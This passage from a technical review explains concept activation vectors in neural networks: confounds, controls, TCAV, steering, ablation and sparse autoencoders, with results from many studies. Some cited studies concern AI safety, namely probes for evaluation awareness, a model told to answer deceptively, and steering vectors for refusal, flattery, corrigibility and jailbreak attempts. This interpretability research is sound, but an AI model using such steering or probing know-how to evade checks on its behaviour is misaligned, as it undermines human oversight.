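A CAV learned from pictures with stripes on the left can stand for "stripes on the left" rather than just "stripes". Such CAVs showed a strong influence on the class "striped triangles on the left", while CAVs for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. A CAV in a convolutional network covers the whole picture, so Nicolson and colleagues could map it back onto the image grid and measure its length at each position. A CAV from a language model usually comes from one token or an average over tokens, so it has no such grid. Finding a similar effect in text would require comparing vectors from texts that mention the concept early with vectors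 from texts that mention it late.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected cosines, and mapping position where possible. They also warn that a concept can seem influential only because its CAV overlaps with another concept's. Apart from the position maps, this advice applies to language models unchanged. However, checking cosines against expectations is a poor fit when the aim is to discover associations, because analysts who discard vectors with surprising cosines will find only the associations they expected.

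### Forcing vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with photographs of celebrities that carry labels for 40 attributes. Attributes that often appear together, such as "beard" and "necktie", got similar CAVs. To separate them, Erogullari and colleagues fitted all the CAVs at once and added a penalty:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the usual loss, here the one for pattern-based CAVs. Each row of C is a CAV of length 1, so CCᵀ is the table of all the cosines, and I is the table they would form if all the CAVs were perpendicular. The penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between different CAVs, counting each pair twice. For two concepts with a cosine of 0.6, it is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. α sets the penalty's weight in the total loss.

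With α between 0.0001 and 1, the CAVs became nearly perpendicular and their average AUC rose slightly. With much larger values, the AUC dropped sharply, because the penalty then outweighs the examples and almost any set of perpendicular directions will satisfy it. Separating the CAVs can also raise the AUC for some concepts while lowering it for others. In one run, it rose most for "Pale Skin" and fell most for "Young".

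Perpendicular CAVs are no evidence that the network represents the concepts separately. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for 40 perpendicular directions, so the penalty can produce them for almost any concepts. Preserved accuracy doesn't prove much either, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 become perpendicular if each turns by about 18 degrees, which is less than the angle between the equally accurate vectors from Scherbakov and colleagues' two story-writing models. Orthogonalised CAVs also can't be used to measure association, because their cosines are zero by design.

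The effects of steering are better evidence. When Erogullari and colleagues added the ordinary "necktie" vector in an image generator, some faces also gained a moustache or glasses. The orthogonalised vector added the tie with much less change to the rest. They also trained a classifier to use a timestamp as a shortcut, in images where the timestamp often appeared with a white box. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector helped slightly on images with timestamps but greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones. When they removed the orthogonalised vector instead, the classifier did well on both. In these cases, part of the overlap was evidently unnecessary for representing the concept. Erogullari and colleagues did not test language models.

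In other cases the overlap may reflect something the model has learned correctly. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering models along one dimension of cultural values also moved them along another. The same two dimensions have a correlation of 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey. An analyst who wants to change one value without the other has reason to remove the overlap between the vectors, but doing so would also remove the evidence of how the model relates the two values.

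### Separating the shared part from the context

A concept's vector can fail in a new context because it contains a confound or because the model represents the concept differently there. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, try to handle both with a method they call CARE. It needs examples from several contexts, or "environments", such as direct requests and requests disguised as role-play. The classifier for environment z computes

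w₀ · h + w_z · h + b

where w₀ is a direction shared by all environments and w_z is an extra direction for that environment. Both have length 1, and w_z must be perpendicular to w₀. The main loss fits the two together. A second term requires w_z to predict the label by itself, and an optional penalty discourages w₀ from working much better in some environments than in others. For a new text, one can use w₀ alone or, if the environment is known, both directions.

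To test the method, Karlekar and colleagues built a strong confound into the training data and then reversed it. In one task, the concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In training, 95% of the singular subjects came in simple phrases and 95% of the plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. A vector that tracked only the type of phrase would be right 95% of the time with the training correlation, 50% with no correlation and 5% with the correlation reversed. The difference in means scored 93.3%, 50.0% and 6.0% in all three models, so it had learned almost nothing about grammatical number.

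The table gives the accuracy in per cent under the training correlation and then under the reversed one.

| Concept and model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CARE, w₀ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 93.3 → 6.0 | 93.2 → 19.2 | 99.4 → 84.5 |
| Singular or plural, Gemma 2B | 93.3 → 6.0 | 92.5 → 9.2 | 94.3 → 68.5 |
| Singular or plural, Ministral 3B | 93.3 → 6.0 | 92.9 → 7.2 | 99.0 → 79.4 |
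| Harmful request, Gemma 2B | 94.7 → 44.0 | 94.5 → 46.5 | 91.0 → 81.5 |
| Harmful request, Qwen2.5 7B (layer 10) | 95.3 → 24.0 | 94.6 → 33.6 | 95.9 → 44.5 |
| Harmful request, Qwen2.5 7B (layer 15) | 94.0 → 22.7 | 94.1 → 37.2 | 93.6 → 51.5 |

CARE did much better than the standard methods, but in Qwen it was still no better than guessing once the correlation was reversed. Adding w_z often made steering more effective, but it could bring the confound back. In Ministral, adding it lowered accuracy under the reversed correlation to 6.1%. On a separate dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, w₀ from Gemma classified 79.7% of prompts correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best competing method.

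Karlekar and colleagues prove that their approach can recover the true directions, but only under strict assumptions. The noise must be normally distributed and equal in all directions, and both labels must be equally common. The environment-specific parts must be perpendicular to the shared part, larger than it, and able to cancel out in a weighted sum. The proof also uses both the main loss and the second term, but tuning switched one of them off in seven of the ten settings they report.

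Most of CARE's advantage in Ministral and GPT-2 doesn't come from knowing the environments. Karlekar and colleagues trained CARE again after flipping half of the environment labels at random, which makes the labels worthless. Under the reversed correlation, w₀ scored 75.0% in Ministral, compared with 77.6% with the original labels, and 88.0% in GPT-2, compared with 83.5%. They present this as robustness to wrong labels, but it also means that most of the advantage must come from some other part of the fitting procedure.

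### Controls

The simplest control is a classifier that sees only the text, usually as counts of words and two-word phrases. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The margin can be small. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe picked the right one of ten emotions 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for words alone and 10% for guessing. The margin also depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.90–0.98 from words alone for toxicity and for attempts to get round a model's safety training. For sentiment, the AUC was 0.83 from words and 0.97 from activations, since phrases like "not bad" are hard to classify from word counts. If a probe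 only matches the baseline, its CAV may track only vocabulary, though the match doesn't prove that it does.

Length should be checked separately, and a non-significant difference in length is weak evidence that it isn't a confound. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) dismisses length as a confound because of a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

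Another control is to repeat the whole procedure with random labels. For a vector that averages the differences between paired texts aᵢ and bᵢ, Noël flips the sign of each difference at random:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ either +1 or −1

A vector built from the same texts, model and method but with random labels has no consistent meaning. It can still score well, because many studies report the best of several dozen layers and count an AUC below 0.5, the chance level, as a success in the other direction. Noël measured scores by their distance from 0.5 and found that random-label vectors reached 70–116% of the published values for evaluation awareness in four models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190 and the random-label average was 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how the prompts were formatted.

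Neither control is enough if the test set shares the training set's confound. A stricter test reverses the correlation between the concept and the confound, as Karlekar and colleagues did, or adds misleading cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries whose wording is misleading about which capabilities they require. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, while two strong text-only classifiers were right about 62% of the time.

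If nobody knows what the confound might be, the best available test is to use a different dataset, writer or way of phrasing the contrast. More examples of the same kind don't help. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes at least nine pairs of wordings, even on a generous assumption about how much the models differ, whereas current studies typically use one.

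## Does the model use what a concept activation vector detects?

An activation carries much information that has little effect on the model's next word. At the end of "The capital of France is", it may encode the text's language, tone and sentence length. A linear classifier could detect any of these, even if the output doesn't depend on it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures presence and use separately. The classifier's accuracy shows whether a concept is present in the activations, and the output's sensitivity to the CAV shows whether the model uses it.

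Researchers can test whether the model uses what a CAV detects by calculating the effect of a tiny step along the CAV, adding a larger amount of it to the activation, or removing it from the activation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the common practice of using probes to shortlist layers and components, then checking the shortlist with causal tests.

### The TCAV test

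The test of use that Kim and colleagues proposed is called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Let h be an input's activation at the chosen layer, v a CAV of length 1, and F(h) the score that the rest of the network computes for a class such as "zebra". The *directional derivative* is the rate at which the score rises as the activation starts to move along the CAV:

S = lim(ε→0) [F(h + εv) − F(h)] / ε = ∇F(h) · v

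The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast the class score rises with each number in the activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that a small step along the concept vector raises the class score for almost all of these inputs, and a TCAV score near 0 usually means that the step lowers it for almost all of them. At 0.5, the concept has no consistent influence.

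Take the toy CAV from earlier, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and four pictures of zebras:

| Picture | Gradient of the "zebra" score | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 3, −3) | −1 |
| 4 | (1, 0, −0.97) | 0.02 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A CAV trained on random pictures also has a TCAV score, which may differ from 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore train each concept's CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negatives each time. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In one network, this test removed CAVs for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras.

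They also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones had relied on the caption. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, what they relied on varied between networks. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern.

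### Problems with the score

Picture 4 counts as much as picture 1 in the TCAV score, although its derivative is a hundred times smaller. Its gradient is so close to perpendicular to the CAV that tilting the CAV by one degree could make the derivative negative, which would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues point out that adding examples makes the CAV more stable, but the sign of the derivative is still random when the concept has almost no influence. They replace the count with an average of Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply it rises. With α = 1, the four pictures average 0.62 whether the last derivative is 0.02 or −0.02.

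A worse problem is that the significance test can find an influence where there should be none. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) applied the test to pairs that should be unrelated, such as texture and the class "great white shark", or colour and "apron", and found a significant TCAV result at every layer tested. A t-test over hundreds of runs can detect a very small departure from 0.5, and the paper found that it also underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary.

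Their alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept's examples, learns a vector from each shuffle and checks how many of these vectors score at least as far from neutral as the real one. For texture and sharks, this alone reduced the false positives from 100% to 60%. Also replacing the derivative with a finite step reduced them to 13%, and correcting for multiple tests then reduced them to zero. Calling these results false positives relies on the researchers' judgement that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, which nobody knows for certain.

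A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of an activation. Suppose the output is max(0, s − 5), where s is the activation's score on the CAV. At s = 3 the derivative is zero, yet a step of 4 along the CAV raises the output from 0 to 2. Pfau and colleagues therefore take an actual step and measure the change:

F(h + αv) − F(h)

To compare the two methods, they trained a network on images of lymph nodes in which cancerous tissue had higher contrast, then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and measured how much each prediction changed. At the layer where the derivative did worst, it identified the more sensitive of two images 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the finite step did so 92% of the time. At three other layers, the derivative was right 68–70% of the time and the finite step 83–91%.

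The result also depends on how the CAV was fitted. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the concept raised only the first of two numbers, but the classifier's weights pointed along (1, −0.8). If the output depends only on the second number, the concept doesn't affect the output, and the derivative along the difference in means is correctly 0. The derivative along the classifier's direction is −0.62 for every input, which looks like a strong, consistent influence. Pahde and colleagues demonstrate this false sensitivity and recommend pattern-based CAVs for TCAV.

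### From class scores to tokens

TCAV is easy to apply to language models turned into classifiers, because they have class scores. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) used it to measure how sensitive abuse classifiers are to explicit and implicit racism about COVID. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, used the size of the derivative instead of counting how often it was positive.

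For a model that writes text, the analyst has to choose an output to differentiate. One natural choice is the log-probability of a particular next token t. If zⱼ is the raw score (the *logit*) that the model gives token j, and pⱼ is that token's probability, then

S = (∇zₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ) · v

The concept thus has to raise the logit of t by more than it raises the average token's. If the question has two possible answers, the analyst can use the difference between their logits instead, and all other tokens drop out:

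S = (∇z_True − ∇z_False) · v

The share of positive signs becomes less informative towards the end of the network. Pfau and colleagues note that if the remaining computation is linear, a step in a fixed direction has the same effect on every input, so the share is always 0 or 1. After the last layer of a language model, the difference between two logits is linear in the activation apart from a rescaling step, so even a random direction would look perfectly consistent there. It is more useful to compare the size of the derivative with its size in other directions.

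Both versions also measure the effect on only the next token. A concept such as sarcasm may greatly change an answer without changing the probability of any single token the analyst would think to track.

### Removing what the probe reads

If the model uses a direction, removing it should change the output. For a CAV of length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (v · h)v

which has a score of zero on the CAV. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this approach to Elazar and colleagues, who found a direction with a probe, removed it and measured the change in performance. They called it *amnesic probing*, and found that how well a probe detects a property need not predict how much the model's performance depends on it.

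Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, combined removal with a derivative. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and studied a probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in each one affected the difference between the logits of "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

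Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the flips didn't come from a general breakdown. But when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12% of answers flipped for the features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe. The probe's features therefore have some effect on the answers, and ranking by derivatives finds features with somewhat more.

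Removing the features made the model less inclined to say "True", but no more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy didn't improve. Such changes could easily be misread as an increase in honesty.

### Steering and its strength

The formula for steering, which researchers usually apply at every token the model writes, is

h′ = h + λv

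The strength λ can be negative, which pushes the output away from the concept. The same λ can be gentle at one layer and violent at another, because activations differ in length between layers and models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical length r of an activation at that layer:

η = |λ| ‖v‖ / r

If activations are typically 40 long, a vector of length 4 with λ = 1.5 gives η = 0.15.

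Steering too weakly has no visible effect, and steering too strongly damages the text, as in the repetitive answers that Scherbakov and colleagues got from Qwen. One likely reason for the damage is that a large step produces an activation that no ordinary text would, so the later layers have to process something unlike anything in their training. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that predicts numbers from a distribution, where the activations for different averages lie along a curve. Steering along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target than steering in a straight line, which distorted them.

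Raj measured how much steering harms other abilities in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He steered seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, and for each chose the strength that had the largest effect without lowering scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by more than a fixed number of percentage points. He then checked these settings on new questions. With a limit of one point, only 37.5% of the settings still had their effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for three points and 76.8% for five. Some of the failures under the one-point limit are probably noise, since tests with 1,172 to 1,500 questions can barely rule out so small a loss. But some of the settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three tests, and the effects carried over unevenly to free-form text.

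### Controls for steering

Steering a model far enough in any direction changes its output, so a steering result means little without other directions to compare it with. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from social events in stories. At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the share of such events by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points. Relative to this random direction, a probe's direction raised the share by 24 to 34 points and, with the sign reversed, lowered it by 18 to 25. The experiment used only one random direction, so it can't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

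A random direction can also be too weak a control, because the model may not use that direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, with other meaningful directions of the same length. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the others exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, well above the random direction's 0.18, but three of the other meaningful directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. If the random direction had been the only control, the Qwen result would have looked specific to the task.

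Raj compared the real vectors with random directions of the same length, directions learned from shuffled labels, and directions that disturb the output on unrelated text just as much. The real vectors had substantially larger effects than all three controls, which is good evidence that these effects depend on what the vectors learned from the labels.

The controls don't show whether the vector affects the concept or something in the answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a standardised steering effect of 4.94 with the original answer labels and 0.00 with the labels reversed. This is probably because the vector pushes the model towards a particular label as well as towards the content, and the two pushes cancel when the labels are reversed. The labels can't explain the whole effect, because it was 5.49 and 4.71 with two other ways of presenting the answers.

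The most convincing evidence of use combines steering with removal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does this for a direction that detects whether an answer is correct. Steering Qwen2 7B along this direction changed the error rate on 617 questions not used to learn it, whereas steering along random directions changed the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Removing the direction also had an effect, so the model's answers depended on something along it even without steering.

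### Why steering is unreliable

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 question pairs and measured how far it shifted the difference between the logits of the two answers on 500 other questions. The average shift was in the intended direction, but the vector made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

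The best clue to whether a vector would work was in its training examples. Each pair of texts gives a difference dᵢ between two activations, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues measured their agreement as the average cosine between each difference and the vector:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, s)

If two pairs have the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.6 with it. The second numbers cancel, so the vector keeps what the differences share but loses the larger part of each. In the sets whose differences had high agreement, steering had larger effects and fewer questions moved in the wrong direction.

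*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, reports that a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector in the sets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long in the sets where it worked worst. The average vector is shorter because the differences partly cancel. If all the differences in a set had the same length, their average cosine with the vector would equal the vector's length divided by that length, so these ratios would correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

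More examples wouldn't have helped, because for most sets the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. In the worst sets, the vector was an average of differences that pointed in many directions, and no single vector can represent all of them.

Changing the training prompts didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing them, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. None was clearly better than the others, and with each of them, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29–43% of the questions. Vectors for the same behaviour made from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Two vectors can thus be almost perpendicular and steer about equally well, which is a reason not to read too much into the angle between vectors for different behaviours.

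The thesis also reports that logistic regression separated the two groups of activations cleanly even in a set where steering worked poorly. This is only weak evidence that the information was present but hard to steer with, because Braun tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations it had learned from.

Other models show the same link between agreement and steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, examined six models and 38 datasets, again with multiple-choice questions. Agreement correlated with the strength of steering at 0.63–0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better:

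SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

In artificial data with a known true direction, both measures were higher the closer the estimated vector was to that direction, with correlations of about 0.9. Steering may therefore fail because the estimated vector is too far from the true direction.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between the two groups' activations did not predict how well steering brought out the behaviour. But size alone does not measure whether the individual differences agree or how widely the activations scatter. The study also judged written answers rather than the logits of two options, and the link may be weaker for written answers.

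All of this evidence is correlational. Braun suggests that high agreement and successful steering may both result from a model representing the behaviour as a single direction. Testing that would require controlling how a model represents a behaviour, which nobody can yet do.

### What follows when steering works

Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it to produce the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls the result of steering a "control handle". To claim that the model computes with the concept, a researcher would need further evidence, for example that the direction works on other kinds of text, affects little else, and combines with the model's other computations as the concept should.

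Adding a vector often changes a model's activations in an unnatural way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* used vectors much larger than the changes that normally occur in the models, so the vectors' effects are weak evidence of what smaller, natural changes do.

We also can't identify a single direction from a model's behaviour, because different vectors can have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the cosine between these vectors is only about 0.2. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large models have many directions that, like the second number, can be added to a steering vector without changing the output. This may partly explain why Braun's seven kinds of prompt gave such different vectors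 with such similar effects.

Removal comes closer to testing normal use, because it takes away something the model produced itself. But it removes everything along the direction. If a CAV for honesty also partly detects calmness, removing it may change the model's answers because the model was using calmness rather than honesty.

### What follows when steering fails

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of their training. From the first of these stages, linear probes detected the right answer to the tasks almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.98. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, this had no larger effect than adding random directions. In four, all early in training, it made the right answer less likely, and in only one did it clearly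 make the right answer more likely.

As training went on, the largest model's own scores came to separate right answers from wrong ones well, with the AUC rising from 0.52 to 0.91. The information must have reached the output by some route, even though pushing along the probe's direction had no effect. Xun writes that a null result doesn't mean steering is impossible. Such a result does count against the assumption that a direction that is good for detecting information is also good for steering.

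The choice of direction may explain part of the failure. Xun steered with the weights of a logistic regression. Correlated noise tilts these weights, so a difference in means might have worked better. A writing vector might also have worked better, because researchers choose it for its effect on the output.

Steering can also fail because the concept isn't a single direction. The days of the week lie on a circle in some models, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the average over all seven steps is close to zero.

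Removal can also miss a concept that the model uses if the activation records that concept in more than one place. Suppose two parts of an activation both record that a text is in French, and the model relies on whichever is larger. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so researchers have to remove both to see that the model was using the information.

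## How are concept activation vectors combined with sparse autoencoders?

Researchers choose the concept that a CAV represents, but the vector is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers, so they can't tell from reading it whether it has picked up a confound. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes activations in terms of thousands of features, most of them labeled, but researchers can't choose the features, and the concept they want may not be among them. Researchers have therefore used SAEs to interpret CAVs, to learn them and to reduce the noise in them.

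### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a few parts. An encoder turns the activation h into a longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activity of one feature. The function σ sets negative and small values to zero, so an activity is never negative. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's activity, adds up the results and adds the constant b_dec. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises as

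‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every concept over all its features. Some SAEs instead keep only the K highest activities and set the rest to zero.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and an SAE has three features, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, let the encoder take the activation's dot product with each direction and set negative results to zero, without adding any constants. For the activation (1, 2), A's activity is 1 and B's is 2. C's dot product is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so C is inactive. The decoder then returns 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2), the original activation.

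Jørgensen and Hansen view an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows in advance. Each row of W_enc contains the weights of one probe and, like other classifier weights, is a filter. The decoder directions are closer to patterns, so researchers usually treat them as the features.

The labels are added later, typically by a language model that generates a possible description of a feature from the texts that activate it most. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

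To steer with a feature, researchers can set its activity to a chosen value α and add back the reconstruction error h − ĥ, so that nothing else changes. If the feature has the direction d and a current activity of a, this gives

h′ = h + (α − a)d

This is ordinary steering along d, except that the strength depends on how active the feature already was.

### Reading a CAV through an SAE

A CAV has as many dimensions as an activation, so one can pass it through the encoder and look up the labels of the features that become active, but this doesn't work as a way to find the concepts in the CAV. A vector for honesty could also contain calmness without a calmness feature appearing in the list. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains why.

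Mayne and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE had 16,384 features, of which an average of 173 are active for each activation. The two strongest features for the vector were 4888, with an activity of 95.0, and 15603, with 36.3. When the researchers encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features were strongest, at 89.1 and 35.9. They were also the top two for six other behaviours, including flattery and refusal. We can therefore learn very little about the CAV from its strongest features.

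The activities come from the encoder's constants, which compensate for large components that activations from real text contain whatever the text is about. For example, ordinary activations point strongly away from feature 4888, and a constant of 86.2 brings its activity back to around zero. Subtracting one group's average from the other's to get the CAV removes this component, along with everything else the groups share, but the encoder still adds its constant. Making the CAV as long as an activation doesn't restore the shared component, so it doesn't help.

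Subtraction also produces negative amounts, which an SAE can't express. In the toy example, suppose the texts with the concept average (1, 2) and those without it average (0, 5). The CAV is (1, −3), because the concept raises A by 1 and lowers B by 3. The encoder gives A an activity of 1, B an activity of 0 and C an activity of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. Its output therefore omits the biggest change, the drop in B, and ranks C highest, although neither group of texts activates C.

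Mayne and colleagues found this in the corrigibility vector. Feature 14004 was active on the answers that resisted correction, so the vector should contain a negative amount of it, but the SAE gave it an activity of zero. Feature 3517 became active instead. It was rarely active on either kind of answer, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 14004. Negative amounts are common. For each of the seven behaviours, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between examples with and without the behaviour, and 44 to 58 of these features were more active on the examples without it.

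They suggest encoding the activation of each text first and subtracting afterwards. In the toy example, the activities are (1, 2, 0) with the concept and (0, 5, 0) without it, so the difference is (1, −3, 0), which is correct. The SAE then processes only ordinary activations, and the difference can include negative amounts. However, each pair of texts now has two reconstruction errors instead of one. (BiasLens, a method for measuring bias, adds the CAV to an activation before encoding it.) Other researchers keep the SAE's directions but replace the encoder with a search for a few features that add up to the vector. This avoids the problem with the constants, but the search must still select between a negative amount of one feature and a positive amount of another that points the other way.

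That question may have no single right answer. Adding the toy CAV to the activation (0, 5) gives (1, 2), and the main effect is that B becomes less active. Adding it to (2, 0) gives (3, −3). B was already inactive in this case, and C's activity rises from 1.2 to 4.2. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the interpretation of a steering vector may therefore depend on the activations it is added to.

### Learning a CAV on SAE features

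Another approach is to train the classifier on z instead of h. Each weight then belongs to a feature with a label, and a penalty that sets most weights to zero leaves a list short enough to read. To get a vector for the original space, one multiplies the weights w by the decoder matrix and scales the result to length 1:

v = W_dec w / ‖W_dec w‖

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, used this method on two systems that grade spoken English. One is built on the language model BERT and processes a transcript, and the other is built on the speech recogniser Whisper and also processes the recording. The concepts were properties of 1,657 speakers, such as gender, first language and level of English. They trained a linear classifier for each concept, then measured the concept's influence on the grade by the cosine between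 its CAV and the gradient of the predicted grade. A cosine near 0 means that a small step along the CAV hardly changes the grade. The paper reports 1 minus this cosine.

| Concept and layer | Numbers per activation | Cosine, ordinary CAV | Cosine, CAV learned on SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch speaker, BERT, first hidden layer | 600 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Dutch speaker, BERT, second hidden layer | 20 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
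| Dutch speaker, Whisper, input to the grading layers | 2,048 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Level A2 or above, BERT, second hidden layer | 20 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Level B2 or above, BERT, second hidden layer | 20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The SAE weakened most of the measured influences, and it did so most in BERT's second hidden layer, where the ordinary CAVs had shown the clearest effects. An auditor who used only the SAE version would conclude that being Dutch hardly matters to the BERT grade. (The 0.48 needn't be unfair, since the Dutch speakers also got higher grades from human examiners, 4.46 on average against 3.64 for the others.)

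The classifiers did better on SAE features. At three of the four layers, the ordinary classifiers for more than half of the first languages gave nearly all speakers the same label. None of the classifiers on SAE features did this. Some of this improvement may only be a closer fit to the training speakers, because the SAEs gave the classifiers more numbers to use, expanding 20 to 80 and 2,048 to 6,144. The accuracies Labroo and colleagues report for the ordinary classifiers also come from the training speakers.

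They attribute the weaker influence to the SAE being trained to reconstruct activations, not to preserve whatever affects the grade, and propose training an SAE on the grade as well. The conversion may also contribute, because the weights w are a filter and needn't match the actual change in the features' activities. If they don't, multiplying them by W_dec won't give the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

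A difference in means doesn't have this problem, but it gains little from the SAE either. Let z̄₊ and z̄₋ be the average feature activities with and without the concept, and ē₊ and ē₋ the average reconstruction errors. Because the decoder is linear,

μ₊ − μ₋ = W_dec(z̄₊ − z̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋)

The vector computed from SAE features is therefore the ordinary difference-in-means vector minus the part that the SAE does not reconstruct. Using an SAE this way can make the vector easier to interpret, but improving it requires treating some features differently from others.

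### Strengthening selected features

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), does this with a method called SDCV. It gives each feature a score for how well it separates the two groups:

s = |z̄₊ − z̄₋| / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

Here z̄₊ and z̄₋ are the feature's average activities in the two groups, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. SDCV takes the k features with the highest scores, multiplies their activities by a factor m between 10 and 100, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. The researchers then compute a CAV from the altered activations in the usual way. For a difference in means, this works out as

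v′ = v + (m − 1) Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ₊ − z̄ⱼ₋)dⱼ

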